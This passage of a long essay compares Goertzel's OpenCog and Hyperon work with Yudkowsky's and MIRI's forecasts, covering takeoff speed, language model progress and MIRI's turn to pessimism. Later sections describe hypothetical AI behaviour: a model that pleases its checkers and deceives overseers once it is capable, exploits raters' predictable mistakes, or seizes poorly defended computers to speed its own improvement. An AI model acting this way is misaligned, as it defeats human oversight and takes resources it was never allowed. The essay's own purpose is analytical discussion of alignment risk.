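| Ethics and engineering together | Revise the theory as each generation of systems supplies evidence | The authors wrote about ethics while developing OpenCog |
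| Building AGI sooner | Do the work while computers are still slow | OpenCog was the authors' attempt |

The goal system was the most developed part. It followed Dietrich Dörner's theory of motivation, in which an agent acts to satisfy demands such as energy, company and certainty, meaning the ability to predict its surroundings. Goertzel and Pitt mainly wanted to see how these demands interacted. They could use their characters to study whether an agent swings back and forth between hunger and curiosity, but could learn little about whether it would treat anyone well when doing so went against its own interests.

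Several of the measures also need time to work. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that a community of AGIs would not protect anyone if one member underwent a hard takeoff and changed its ethics in the process, because the others would be too weak to stop it. Making self-improvement slow and social would help only if developers everywhere did the same.

Goertzel and Pitt argued for building AGI sooner because the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of their day than on those of ten years later. If serious work started early, researchers could revise their ethics as they went, whereas a late start would let people who care little about ethics rush ahead with powerful hardware and good tools. This argument anticipated the 2020s fairly well, when AI moved much faster than the study of its ethics. But early work also gives ideas and tools to the people who later rush, and it provides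 more time for ethics only if the early systems are good enough to learn from.

### How OpenCog works

OpenCog's designers wanted several AI methods to share one memory and help one another. That memory, Atomspace, is a network of nodes and links. One node can stand for Fritz and another for frogs in general, and a link between them can record that Fritz is a frog. Unlike links in an ordinary network, which join only nodes, a link in Atomspace can also point to another link, so the system can record that Anna doubts that Fritz is a frog. Hyperon, the later version, also keeps its programs in Atomspace. These programs are written in a new language, MeTTa, and can inspect and rewrite themselves or one another.

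Suppose a character in a game has to bring its owner a green animal from a garden. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates MeTTa with two rules the character could use: anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog, and frogs are green. Atomspace records that Fritz croaks and eats flies, but not that he is green. The rules turn the search for something green into a search for a frog, and then for something that croaks and eats flies, which finds Fritz. If the character asks whether Sam is green but doesn't know his habits, it is left with the question of whether he croaks and eats flies, which it could settle by watching him. It doesn't conclude that Sam is some other colour.

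Real rules have exceptions, and OpenCog handles these with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a method of reasoning from uncertain premises. Suppose Fritz's habits make it 90% likely that he is a frog, and that 80% of the frogs in the garden and 30% of the other animals there are green. The chance that Fritz is green is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75%.

With a large memory, this kind of reasoning takes a lot of computation. If the character can choose among 1,000 facts at each of three steps, there are a billion possible chains of reasoning. OpenCog's attention system, Economic Attention Allocation, gives every item in Atomspace an importance value, which spreads along the links. The owner's request makes "green" important, and some of that importance passes to "frog" and then to Fritz. Other processes then focus on the items above a threshold. If 20 facts are above it, the number of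 three-step chains falls to 8,000, but the character will fail if it needs a fact below the threshold.

It still has to catch Fritz, and for that it can use evolutionary learning. This method starts with a batch of small programs, such as "run to the frog and grab it" or "wait, creep closer, then grab it". It tests them in a simulation, keeps the ones that do best, and makes new programs by altering and combining them, so after many rounds it may have a program that no one wrote.

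Goertzel calls the hoped-for benefit of combining these methods cognitive synergy. When one method gets stuck, it should be able to translate its unfinished work into a form that another can use. If evolutionary learning keeps producing programs that scare Fritz away, PLN might infer from earlier chases that frogs flee from fast movement, and the search could then skip every program that begins with running. If PLN has too little evidence about frogs, the simulation can supply some. Each method alone wastes enormous effort on large problems, and the designers hoped that combining them would avoid enough of that waste to make general intelligence practical.

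Goertzel has described the translations mathematically, but experiments are needed to show whether the help is worth the resources it takes. Suppose a system scores 50 on some test, 54 with PLN added, 53 with the attention system added, and 65 with both. Separately, the additions are worth 4 and 3 points, so the other 8 come from their working together. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (2026), Goertzel proposed comparisons like this for his team's newest system and listed the possibility that the parts would not reinforce one another as one way the project could go wrong. He and his co-authors had set out the design in a two-volume book in 2014, but its central claim still needed a systematic test in 2026.

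### What the team built and measured

OpenCog grew out of the Novamente Cognition Engine, which Goertzel's company had used for limited work in language processing and signal analysis. After 2008 its developers used OpenCog to run characters in virtual worlds and parts of the software for humanoid robots. By 2023 the eldercare robot Grace used language models, specially trained neural networks and OpenCog, which handled some of the meaning and memory in its conversations. A good conversation with Grace is weak evidence about OpenCog, because the language models may be responsible for most of its quality.

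These projects showed that the software could be useful, but not how close it was to general intelligence. In *From here to AGI*, a roadmap for the field, Goertzel and Yu described AGI architectures as partially implemented and inadequately tested. OpenCog's maintainers call what remains in the project's main code repository mostly obsolete and very far from the stated goal of AGI, and warn that some of the code no longer compiles.

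The developers decided to start again because OpenCog was hard to use and did not scale well. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a standard deep learning library, but found the combination inefficient because OpenCog ran much more slowly than neural network software, especially on graphics processors. Goertzel also wanted a system that made better use of his newer mathematics. In the 2023 paper, he conceded that OpenCog had largely failed to attract the large volunteer community its name implied, partly because newcomers had no simple, impressive demonstrations to build on.

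Goertzel and colleagues planned an alpha version of Hyperon, the rewrite, for about March 2024. The ASI Alliance, a group of projects that includes Goertzel's SingularityNET, announced a "Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1" at a technology conference in Lisbon in 2025. In 2026 Goertzel told Shapira that the infrastructure basically worked after three years of building, and that the team was moving two decades of prototypes onto it.

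The most visible product so far is OmegaClaw, which Goertzel's *DeAI After Mythos* (2026) describes as a framework for agents with better security, reasoning and memory than OpenClaw, a popular program of the same type. Such a program repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action, carries it out and returns the result to the model. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, rebuilt this loop in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa and connected it to Atomspace. OmegaClaw can therefore record what it did and why, reason over that record, and rewrite parts of its own code during a conversation with a user. Goertzel said it was the first practical system in his career to be far more capable than he had expected from what he put in, though he acknowledged that it was drawing on the abilities of language models.

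Little measurement supports this impression. The essay on recursive self-improvement reports no public benchmark scores for OmegaClaw or the systems before it. Goertzel told Shapira that the gains didn't necessarily show up on benchmarks, and that ChatGPT hadn't been the best on any benchmark at its release either. But by his own account ChatGPT was second or third on many of them, so benchmarks did reflect its ability.

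At a meeting the day after the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco, Goertzel's team realized that it had no set of tests for general intelligence. It then used AI agents to help design one, which includes a maze, a simulated robot garden and a collection of mathematical proofs. Goertzel wants groups of OmegaClaw agents to add one component from his research papers at a time, test the result against the previous version, and keep the component only if it helps. He is spinning out a company, BGI Labs (short for "beneficial general intelligence"), to do this on a larger scale and to sell products based on the same agents.

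The plan includes sensible protections against self-deception, such as hidden problems and deliberately bad agents that should get low scores. Ordinary specialized programs would also attempt each test, to show how much of it needs general intelligence. If the team publishes the results, outsiders can judge the architecture on evidence for the first time.

### Why ten years were not enough

In 2026 Goertzel recalled giving several talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", which made the forecast conditional on effort from the start. The New Atlantis (2009) reported a slightly different version. At that year's Singularity Summit, he said his 2006 talk had been called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and that seven years were left. Nobody had built human-level AGI by 2016. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reported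 that he expected it in five to twenty years, and he told Shapira in 2026 that 2029 was a good estimate.

Goertzel explains the miss by saying that humanity did not try, because the people who control its resources took no serious interest until ChatGPT. He has good grounds for saying that OpenCog was short of money and people. In 2012 the system still ran mostly on a single machine, and in 2023 a small group was doing most of the work on Hyperon. Neural networks also improved enormously when companies could afford to make them larger, so logic and evolutionary learning might improve in the same way if they were scaled up.

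But a forecast that depends on everyone trying very hard can't be proved wrong unless they do. Another explanation is that more money would not have helped because the design didn't scale. The developers gave poor scalability as a reason for the rewrite, though that may have been a fault of the old software that better engineering could fix. A deeper problem is that OpenCog's parts work in different ways and somebody has to fit them to one another, whereas a single training procedure adjusts all of a neural network's weights together. Ten components make 45 pairs that may need adjusting, and 20 make 190. Goertzel wrote in 2026 that tuning dozens of blindly combined components at once becomes intractable. To avoid this, he now plans to add them one at a time, which suggests that a larger budget in 2006 might have produced a larger system that was even harder to tune.

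OpenCog was also short of money partly because it had not proved itself in practice. Goertzel told Shapira that people invest heavily in a technology only after it has done so. In 2020 he blamed inadequate funding and unsuitable computers for the slow progress towards AGI, but he did not think resources were enough by themselves. The large AI companies had plenty of money and computers, and he thought they were using them to pursue intellectual dead ends.

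His team could test the two explanations on Hyperon by giving the system ten times as much computing power and knowledge, then a hundred times as much, and measuring its performance on unseen problems each time. If the scores kept rising with the same amount of human help, the case for blaming a lack of resources would be much stronger. If they levelled off, or if each increase needed another round of repairs by experts, the design would be more likely to be at fault. The team would have to keep the same language model inside Hyperon throughout, so that gains from a better model weren't mistaken for gains from Hyperon itself. It should also run the same model at the same cost without Atomspace, to see what the rest of the architecture adds.

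Goertzel's belief in emergence makes a negative result harder to interpret. He thinks 20 mechanisms together may achieve what no 19 of them can, so a disappointing system might always be missing just one component. But he also predicts that any worthwhile component will improve at least some measurements as soon as the team adds it. If component after component failed to do so, he would have little reason to expect a sudden improvement at the end. Even success would not fully vindicate the 2006 forecast, because Hyperon has new foundations and now draws on language models that did not exist then.

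### What OpenCog taught about machine ethics

OpenCog produced very little of the promised research on ethics, although safety was among its stated aims from early on. In *Project details for OpenCog*, the contributor ferrouswheel (2009) wrote that the project's long-term goal included developing tools and protocols for AGI safety. Goertzel and his colleagues later published theories of how an AGI's moral understanding might mature, from an early selfish stage to one that joins empathy with principle. To test such a theory, they needed a system that could notice other people's interests and sometimes act against its own. The game characters of 2012 were far from that. The proof-first researchers could work on their theorems before capable AI existed, but Goertzel had nothing to study until the engineering succeeded.

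When Goertzel and his colleagues ran experiments on machine ethics, they used other people's systems. The Hyperon paper describes tests in which GPT-4, Llama and other language models predicted what a highly ethical person would do in various situations better than most people did. Goertzel concluded that an AGI would have no trouble learning what human ethics requires. He expected more difficulty with people who trick an AI into misreading a situation, and with weighing ethics against the practical demands of daily life. These findings are useful and required observation, as he had always said they would, but they did not come from the architecture he had spent decades developing.

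OmegaClaw has begun to provide some evidence. It occasionally rewrites its code so badly that it stops working, or misunderstands its user and does the wrong thing. Goertzel's team responded by having it copy itself and test changes on the copy first, a modest version of the careful self-improvement that he and Pitt had recommended. The failures so far have mostly been failures of competence. When Goertzel spoke to Shapira, OmegaClaw didn't yet have the goal system that is supposed to make it compassionate. He planned to add it by the end of the summer and to start experimenting with OmegaClaw's alignment in the autumn of 2026. Shapira also asked at what point his projects stop maximizing capability and give up some of it for better alignment. Goertzel answered that they hadn't reached that point yet.

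## How language models compared with what each side expected

While Goertzel's team was building OpenCog, other researchers found a faster approach. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in an annual contest for recognizing objects in photographs. None of the network's five best guesses was correct for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The margin came less from new theory than from a large collection of labelled images and two graphics processors, chips made for video games that are also good at training neural networks. Companies soon applied the same approach to speech, translation and board games.

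In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a kind of network that handles long passages of text efficiently on graphics chips. Developers found that a transformer predicted text better, by fairly regular amounts, as they gave it more weights, text and computing power. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and its GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. GPT-3 could translate or write short programs after reading a few examples, although nobody had trained it specifically for either task. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, developers trained models to reason at length before answering and built agents that can search files and run code.

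### What each side had said in advance

Both sides had put their expectations on record by 2013. Yudkowsky's December 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff* described how he thought an AI would improve itself. He argued the point with Hanson again in June 2011, and a LessWrong reader wrote down much of Yudkowsky's side in *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) transcribes a long argument that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had with three friendly critics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. On the other side, Goertzel had set out most of his expectations in his 2010 essay.

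| Question | The institute's side | Goertzel | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would people design AGI or train it? | Yudkowsky in 2011: design it, after about ten more deep insights. Muehlhauser in 2013: the fastest route was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI | In 2010: design an architecture, then let it learn from experience | Companies trained huge networks and wrote ordinary software around them |
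| Would a small team or a large industry build it? | Yudkowsky in 2011: a small team with a working prototype | In 2010 he was building OpenCog with an open-source team | A few companies with enormous computing budgets lead the field |
| Could people read its goals? | Yudkowsky in 2013: only with a huge effort that most developers would not make | In 2012 he and Pitt planned explicit top-level goals | Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights |
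| Would it arrive suddenly? | Yudkowsky in *Hard Takeoff*: yes, once an AI could do AI theory | In 2010: the approach to human level would be somewhat gradual | The approach has taken years, and what follows it is still unknown |
| Would weak general systems exist long enough to study? | Yudkowsky in 2013: commercial AI would stay well below human levels of abstraction | In 2010: yes, as artificial toddlers, game characters and household robots | Yes, as chatbots and software agents |

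### Basements and data centres

Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. A small team would combine a few insights of its own with published ones and build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He did not think anyone would solve AI just by adding more people or computers. His reasons came partly from biology. The human genome is small, and he thought most of it was junk, so the brain's design could not be very complicated. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people and separated from them only about five million years ago, yet no chimpanzee does science, so a modest change in design had apparently made an enormous difference.

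Companies then made most of their progress by using more computing power. The comparison between human and chimpanzee brains fits that outcome about as well as it fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on insights, since the most visible difference between the two is size. Yudkowsky had noticed this himself, and he expected a larger artificial brain to bring large gains once somebody had the right design. The transformer and a few other inventions could count towards his ten insights, but no small project with modest computing power could have exploited them.

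Hanson expected many organizations to develop many separate pieces of intelligence, with improvements leaking from one organization to another so that nobody got far ahead. The leading companies have stayed fairly close together, but the pieces have not turned out to be separate. A single network can write essays, prove theorems and repair software, which is closer to Yudkowsky's belief that intelligence does not divide into many small specialities.

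Yudkowsky's judgement of neural networks was worse. In 2013, a year after the Toronto result, he told Steinhardt that they were still around "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered that they were the hottest thing in the field. Yudkowsky replied that the newer networks had better theoretical justification and more transparent internals, which he took to be the general trend. In the same conversation, Amodei guessed that Google would probably build a vision system comparable to the human cortex within 10 or 20 years.

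In 2008, Yudkowsky was annoyed that admirers of opaque networks seemed proud of not understanding them, but he had never needed to claim that such networks could not work. *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later LessWrong thread on his essay about this, includes the claim that real progress requires understanding what you are trying to make. A reader objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that beat the alternatives. Another reader, commenting on *Hard Takeoff*, suspected that an AI's code would be fairly short and its mind mostly a vast set of learned numbers, which the AI might find as hard to understand as people would. These two readers anticipated language models better than Yudkowsky or Goertzel did. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalized earlier and faster than the view he had defended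 to Hanson suggested.

### Grown and not designed

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI describe modern AI systems as grown, not crafted. They consider this worse than the case MIRI had worked on, in which the makers would at least know what goal they had installed. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay on the book's website, argues that people often mistake what is mysterious today for something unknowable in principle, as vitalists once did with life. On that view, scientists could eventually understand minds well enough to design one, but companies have gone ahead without that understanding.

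Yudkowsky gave the reasons for this view in 2013, so he did not invent it to excuse a failed forecast. He said that developers who start with an architecture for friendly AI can safely use opaque parts inside it, such as a neural network for vision, because the architecture limits the damage a bad part can do. He was much more pessimistic about developers who start with a powerful opaque system and try to add friendliness afterwards. He imagined an AI that has made people happy 10,000 times in a row by making them smile. Its programmers don't realize from this excellent record that it values only the smiles, and they find out when it becomes able to cover everything in smiley faces.

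Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI with such crude goals would be too badly built to get that far. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and a smile, and that the programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood. Language models support him on this narrow point, since a system can know about a human value without being motivated by it.

Much of the disagreement depended on transparency, which Amodei called the "linchpin point". Yudkowsky said that if friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because people could see what an AI was thinking. He expected developers to pursue performance first, look inside the system afterwards, and use it anyway if looking inside was hard, which describes the last decade fairly well. He had suggested to Bostrom, for a handbook chapter on machine ethics, that a bank's neural network might reject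 black applicants without being told their race, by relying on something correlated with it. He said something very like this later happened.

### The early systems Goertzel wanted

Goertzel was right about the existence of weak general systems, and Yudkowsky was wrong. In the conversation Open Philanthropy published, Steinhardt argued that companies would want AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down, and would therefore look for ways to teach goals indirectly. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on this, Steinhardt could name only modest experiments, such as inferring drivers' preferences from how they drove. Yudkowsky expected the neglect to last another 30 years. Within ten years, companies were routinely training chatbots on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers. This crude version of what Steinhardt had in mind is now a large industry.

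Karnofsky, like Goertzel, had argued for learning from real systems. He expected plenty of chances for testing before anyone had to give a powerful AI its final goals, and he thought experimenting on a real AI in a laboratory would be a better way to work on the problem than pure theory. Yudkowsky replied that lessons from weak systems might not carry over, because many conditions would change at once when an AI became superintelligent. Steinhardt pointed out that the world changes all the time, and that a system unable to cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky conceded that the problems were similar at a deep enough level, "which is why there's any hope whatsoever".

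The early systems also differed from the toddler-like AI Goertzel had described, which would be weak at nearly everything and mature while its teachers watched. Language models could write passable college essays but still made mistakes that no child would make. In his May 2026 debate with Shapira, Goertzel said that nobody had foreseen the pattern in which software would reach human or superhuman ability. This unevenness matters for his plan, which relied on some system plainly showing the intelligence of a very clever person before any takeoff. An AI that is superhuman at programming but unreliable at remembering last week's conversation gives a much less obvious warning.

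### Whether scale was enough

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods able to use ever more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own ideas of how thinking works. OpenCog, with its designed memory, logic and attention, looks like another example of the methods that lost.

When Shapira raised this, Goertzel agreed that human-level AI needs computers approaching the brain's power, which he said Kurzweil's forecasts had assumed all along, but he rejected the idea that scale is all anyone needs. His evidence was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code had recently become public by accident. He said the code was 600,000 lines long and called it "neural-symbolic hackery", meaning that Anthropic had surrounded its network with the kind of hand-written logic he had long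 recommended.

A line count is poor evidence of where an agent's ability comes from. Any commercial program needs a lot of code for its display, permissions and error messages, and Goertzel gave no breakdown of the count. OmegaClaw, an agent program that greatly impressed him, runs on a loop of a couple of hundred lines. A fair test would be to give one model the same programming tasks twice, first with a bare loop and then with the full program.

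OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the organization ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning available from one request to the next. The size of the gain supports Goertzel's point that memory is a weakness of these systems. But the adapter contained no logic engine or theory of attention, so the network still solved the puzzles with its own reasoning.

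Goertzel's better argument concerns learning. A person learns and thinks at the same time, but companies train a language model, freeze its weights and release it. Adjusting the weights further to teach it new material would tend to overwrite what it had learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Goertzel doubts that a frozen model will become AGI, however many external memories engineers attach. He noted that Sutton's own project still suffers from forgetting at a larger scale. But Sutton never claimed that computing power makes new algorithms unnecessary, so he and Goertzel could agree that AI needs a better way to learn and still disagree about whether anybody should design the rest of the mind by hand.

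Goertzel's complaint about creativity has held up poorly. In May he said that language models only recombine, in a shallow way, what people have fed into them. In September OpenAI presented a solution proposed by an internal model to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Goertzel could reply that mathematical agents depend on separate software to check their proofs, a combination he had told Shapira was the key to their success. But a checker only rejects bad proofs, so the model still had to come up with a good one.

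### Whether AGI has already arrived

When OpenAI released Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. If they are right, Goertzel was wrong about the route to AGI when he wrote in 2025 that "of course" scaled-up language models would not produce it, because they lack the necessary cognitive architecture.

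Neither executive named a definition or a test. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had already proposed, and noted that the field has never agreed on one. One of the most relevant, ARC-AGI-3, gives an agent no written instructions, so the agent has to explore, infer the goal and plan. In 2013 Yudkowsky had described a related task that reinforcement learning had not achieved, in which an AI that had never heard of video games would watch someone play *Super Mario Bros.* and work out that the player wanted to survive. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, but ARC Prize itself warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

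Astra's other scores are uneven. The AGI Society lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines. It also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed a different standard that requires a system to complete at least eight of ten very different tasks. The AGI Society also observed that a stronger model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra formalized and verified it, so it would be a mistake to credit one system with everything OpenAI's systems can do together.

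If AGI means doing roughly the full range of human intellectual work, a model that fails more than half of one set of agent tasks is not quite AGI, though few people would do well on all of those tasks either. Someone who follows Goertzel and requires an AGI to keep learning from its own experience will reject the label more firmly. The old dispute depends less on the label than on whether AI can do AI research, because Yudkowsky and Goertzel both expected the dangerous acceleration to begin then.

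### How fast AI might improve itself

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky used bonds to illustrate two kinds of growth. An investor who spends the interest gains the same amount every year, so the gain after time t is m × t. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest earns in proportion to what he already has (dy/dt = m × y), so his wealth grows exponentially, as e^(mt). Human technology had improved roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky argued that once improved computers started doing the research, it would be odd for progress to follow the same curve. Either each improvement would soon fail to produce another, or growth would explode. He thought a moderate takeoff was unlikely because it required diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

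But growth can look moderate for a long time even if the returns aren't exactly right. Suppose an AI's ability doubles in the first year. If every later doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, ability becomes infinite after about 14 years. If every doubling takes 7% more time, ability still doubles about ten times in those 14 years. The two paths look much alike for the first few years. One of the essay's readers similarly objected that m could take any value and that no line separates fast growth from slow. Another argued that if takeoff had to wait for an AI able to rewrite an AI textbook, people might get years or even decades of warning. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) later presented the returns on this kind of reinvestment as open questions.

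The essay also described how an AI could suddenly start improving faster without any clever research. A slowly improving AI might take over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent more of them. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, that would still be a large gain. Yudkowsky thought this possible because hardware had advanced far beyond anyone's knowledge of how to use it for thinking. Today's leading models already fill large data centres, which leaves much less idle hardware for a sudden expansion, although a more efficient algorithm could have the same effect as adding hardware.

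Goertzel's 2010 forecast of a gradual climb covered only the approach to human level. In 2026 he told Shapira he expected human-level AGI around 2029, perhaps two years earlier or three years later, and a massive increase beyond that level six to 12 months after that. He allowed that much time only because an AGI might be as cautious about altering itself as he would be about putting a soldering iron into his own head. He said an AGI could become ten or a hundred times as efficient on the same machines by rewriting its software, and small changes at chip factories might bring a similar gain a year or two later.

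Goertzel and Yudkowsky no longer differ much about how quickly human-level AI would become superhuman. Goertzel forecasts that it would be significantly superhuman within a year and vastly superhuman a year or two after that. This poses a difficulty for his method, because researchers would have to learn nearly everything they need from systems that fall short of AGI.

Goertzel based his forecast on how good language models already are at mathematics, programming and engineering, and on how much existing software could be improved. As an example, he said a very advanced AGI would find the Linux operating system poorly optimized.

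Astra's scores support him, at least on mathematics. But they show how well one model does on set tasks, and none measures how much the model speeds up AI research.

A large gain in one part of research can make a small difference to the whole. Suppose a project spends half its time on programming and half on work that AI does not speed up. If AI makes the programming three times as fast, the project becomes 1.5 times as fast, and even instant programming would only double its speed. Explosive growth would require AI to speed up the other half too, including any work that depends on building chips and data centres.

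Many forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they used to. Shapira recalled that forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, had moved from about 2050 to the early 2030s as language models improved. He had changed his own forecast in the same way. But these forecasts don't cover how fast AGI will improve after it arrives.

Nobody has yet shown a chain of gains in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up again by at least as much. A few more years of gradual progress would not refute Yudkowsky, because his firm prediction concerns AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and he is less sure what happens below that level. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty sooner by publishing how much faster their research goes with AI than without it when both use the same amount of computing power. Without that comparison,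 faster progress may only reflect bigger data centres.

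## Why MIRI came to think alignment would not be solved in time

In December 2020, Nate Soares announced that MIRI's newer research had largely failed. Over the next three years, MIRI's leaders concluded that nobody in the field would solve alignment before companies built superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, and that the result would probably be human extinction. Alignment is the newer name for the Friendly AI problem, which is how to get a powerful AI to pursue goals that people can live with.

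### From one programme to the whole field

In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked incredibly grim and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On April Fools' Day 2022 he told LessWrong readers that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that they should help humanity achieve "death with dignity". The post's title was partly a joke, but he meant the pessimism. He wrote that MIRI had not solved the problem and at least knew it had not. He gave Paul Christiano's alternative schemes no chance of working. He expected the best research on reading neural networks to produce, at most, a speculative warning that managers would find reasons to ignore.

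He measured dignity by humanity's odds of survival, the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying out. On this scale, a project that raises the chance of survival from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 earns as much dignity as one that raises it from a third to a half, because both double the odds. He wanted people to keep doing useful work even if they expected to lose, and to stop betting on convenient assumptions. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is one in 3,125.

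Whether this advice makes sense depends on how bad the odds are. *Success without dignity*, a reply to this outlook, argues that humanity's chance of survival isn't close to zero and that we could survive partly by luck. If the chance is somewhere in the middle, doubling the odds raises it substantially, and people have an ordinary reason to try.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* followed in June 2022 and listed 43 reasons for his pessimism. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and some of MIRI's staff found them more impressive than they had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI in less than ten years. Their median estimate was nine years and their mean was 14.6, with one person estimating 52.

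In January 2024 MIRI gave two reasons for putting policy and public communication ahead of research. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful that governments would act, because officials and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

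This was a considerable change from *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky had written that people can't simply decide not to build AGI. He argued that because graphics chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, restraint by the leading companies would only delay the problem unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. MIRI, which still hadn't solved the technical problem of alignment, now asked governments to attempt something close to a worldwide stop.

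MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations researchers in 2024. A reader of its June 2024 newsletter was surprised, because the point of a pause in AI development is to use the extra time for something, and MIRI thought somebody had to do this research. That December, MIRI wrote that its own research and the wider field's had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.

MIRI said much the same in 2026. In May it called catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. In its current description of itself, it says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and calls extinction the default outcome. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, had resigned and publicly warned about the race to self-improving superintelligence.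 That autumn MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing the resignation and calls for a possible slowdown from AI executives and over a thousand employees. This shows that more people share the worry, including some who build the systems, but it adds no technical reason for it.

### What Yudkowsky no longer asked for

By 2022 Yudkowsky was asking for far less than proof of safety. In *AGI Ruin* he said he would accept any sufficiently powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, regardless of how its makers achieved this. He thought AI developers were not on course to meet even that standard.

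He didn't think the problem was impossible. He imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, and guessed that people who had it could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared this to the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a function called the sigmoid between their layers, which made networks with many layers hard to train. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, worked better. Alignment might have equally simple solutions, but he doubted that anyone would have decades to find them.

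### How an AI could pass every test and still be dangerous

The newest part of the argument comes from deep learning. Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, and different goals can produce the same outputs. Suppose a company trains a model to report honestly on its work, and checkers catch every false report. A model whose goal is to tell the truth would earn the same score as one whose goal is to please the checkers, so training would not favor the truthful one. The difference would appear only when the model could fool the checkers.

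Earlier, the worry was mainly that programmers would write down the wrong goal. In 2022, Yudkowsky worried that developers had no general method for putting any chosen goal into a network, or for confirming that it was there. His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more surviving descendants, but people ended up wanting food, sex and friendship, and used contraception once it was available.

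He also argued that training corrects false beliefs better than bad goals. A model with a false belief about the world makes wrong predictions, which training penalizes, but a model with a bad goal may behave perfectly on every test, so nothing corrects the goal. He therefore expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour. Human ratings add another problem because people make predictable mistakes, and a model that learns exactly what people reward will learn to exploit those mistakes.

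Yudkowsky had already told Karnofsky in 2013 that alignment may hold in weak systems and fail in strong ones. *AGI Ruin* applies this claim to training. It argues that developers can't correct an AI after it has killed them, so they have to train it in safe situations and hope the results carry over to dangerous ones. A weak AI also has no real opportunity to overthrow its developers, so they can't observe whether it would take one.

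Some problems may not appear until an AI is capable enough to deceive its overseers. Yudkowsky guessed that deception comes about midway in the order in which problems arise, so about half of them would first appear in systems that might already be deceptive. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, which is close to what Goertzel had recommended. But they would have to foresee all of the dangerous problems, reproduce them realistically and find remedies that still work on a much stronger AI.

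Yudkowsky also kept the proof-first case's claim that the first serious failure can't be undone. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but no one would survive this one to learn from it. He thought competition made the problem worse, estimating that two years after one developer could destroy the world, five others could too. A careful company would therefore gain little by building a weak, safe system and stopping there. It would need an AI strong enough to prevent the others from building a dangerous one. He called an intervention like this a pivotal act and gave the example of destroying all the world's graphics chips. He said he wasn't recommending this, only indicating how much power the AI would need.

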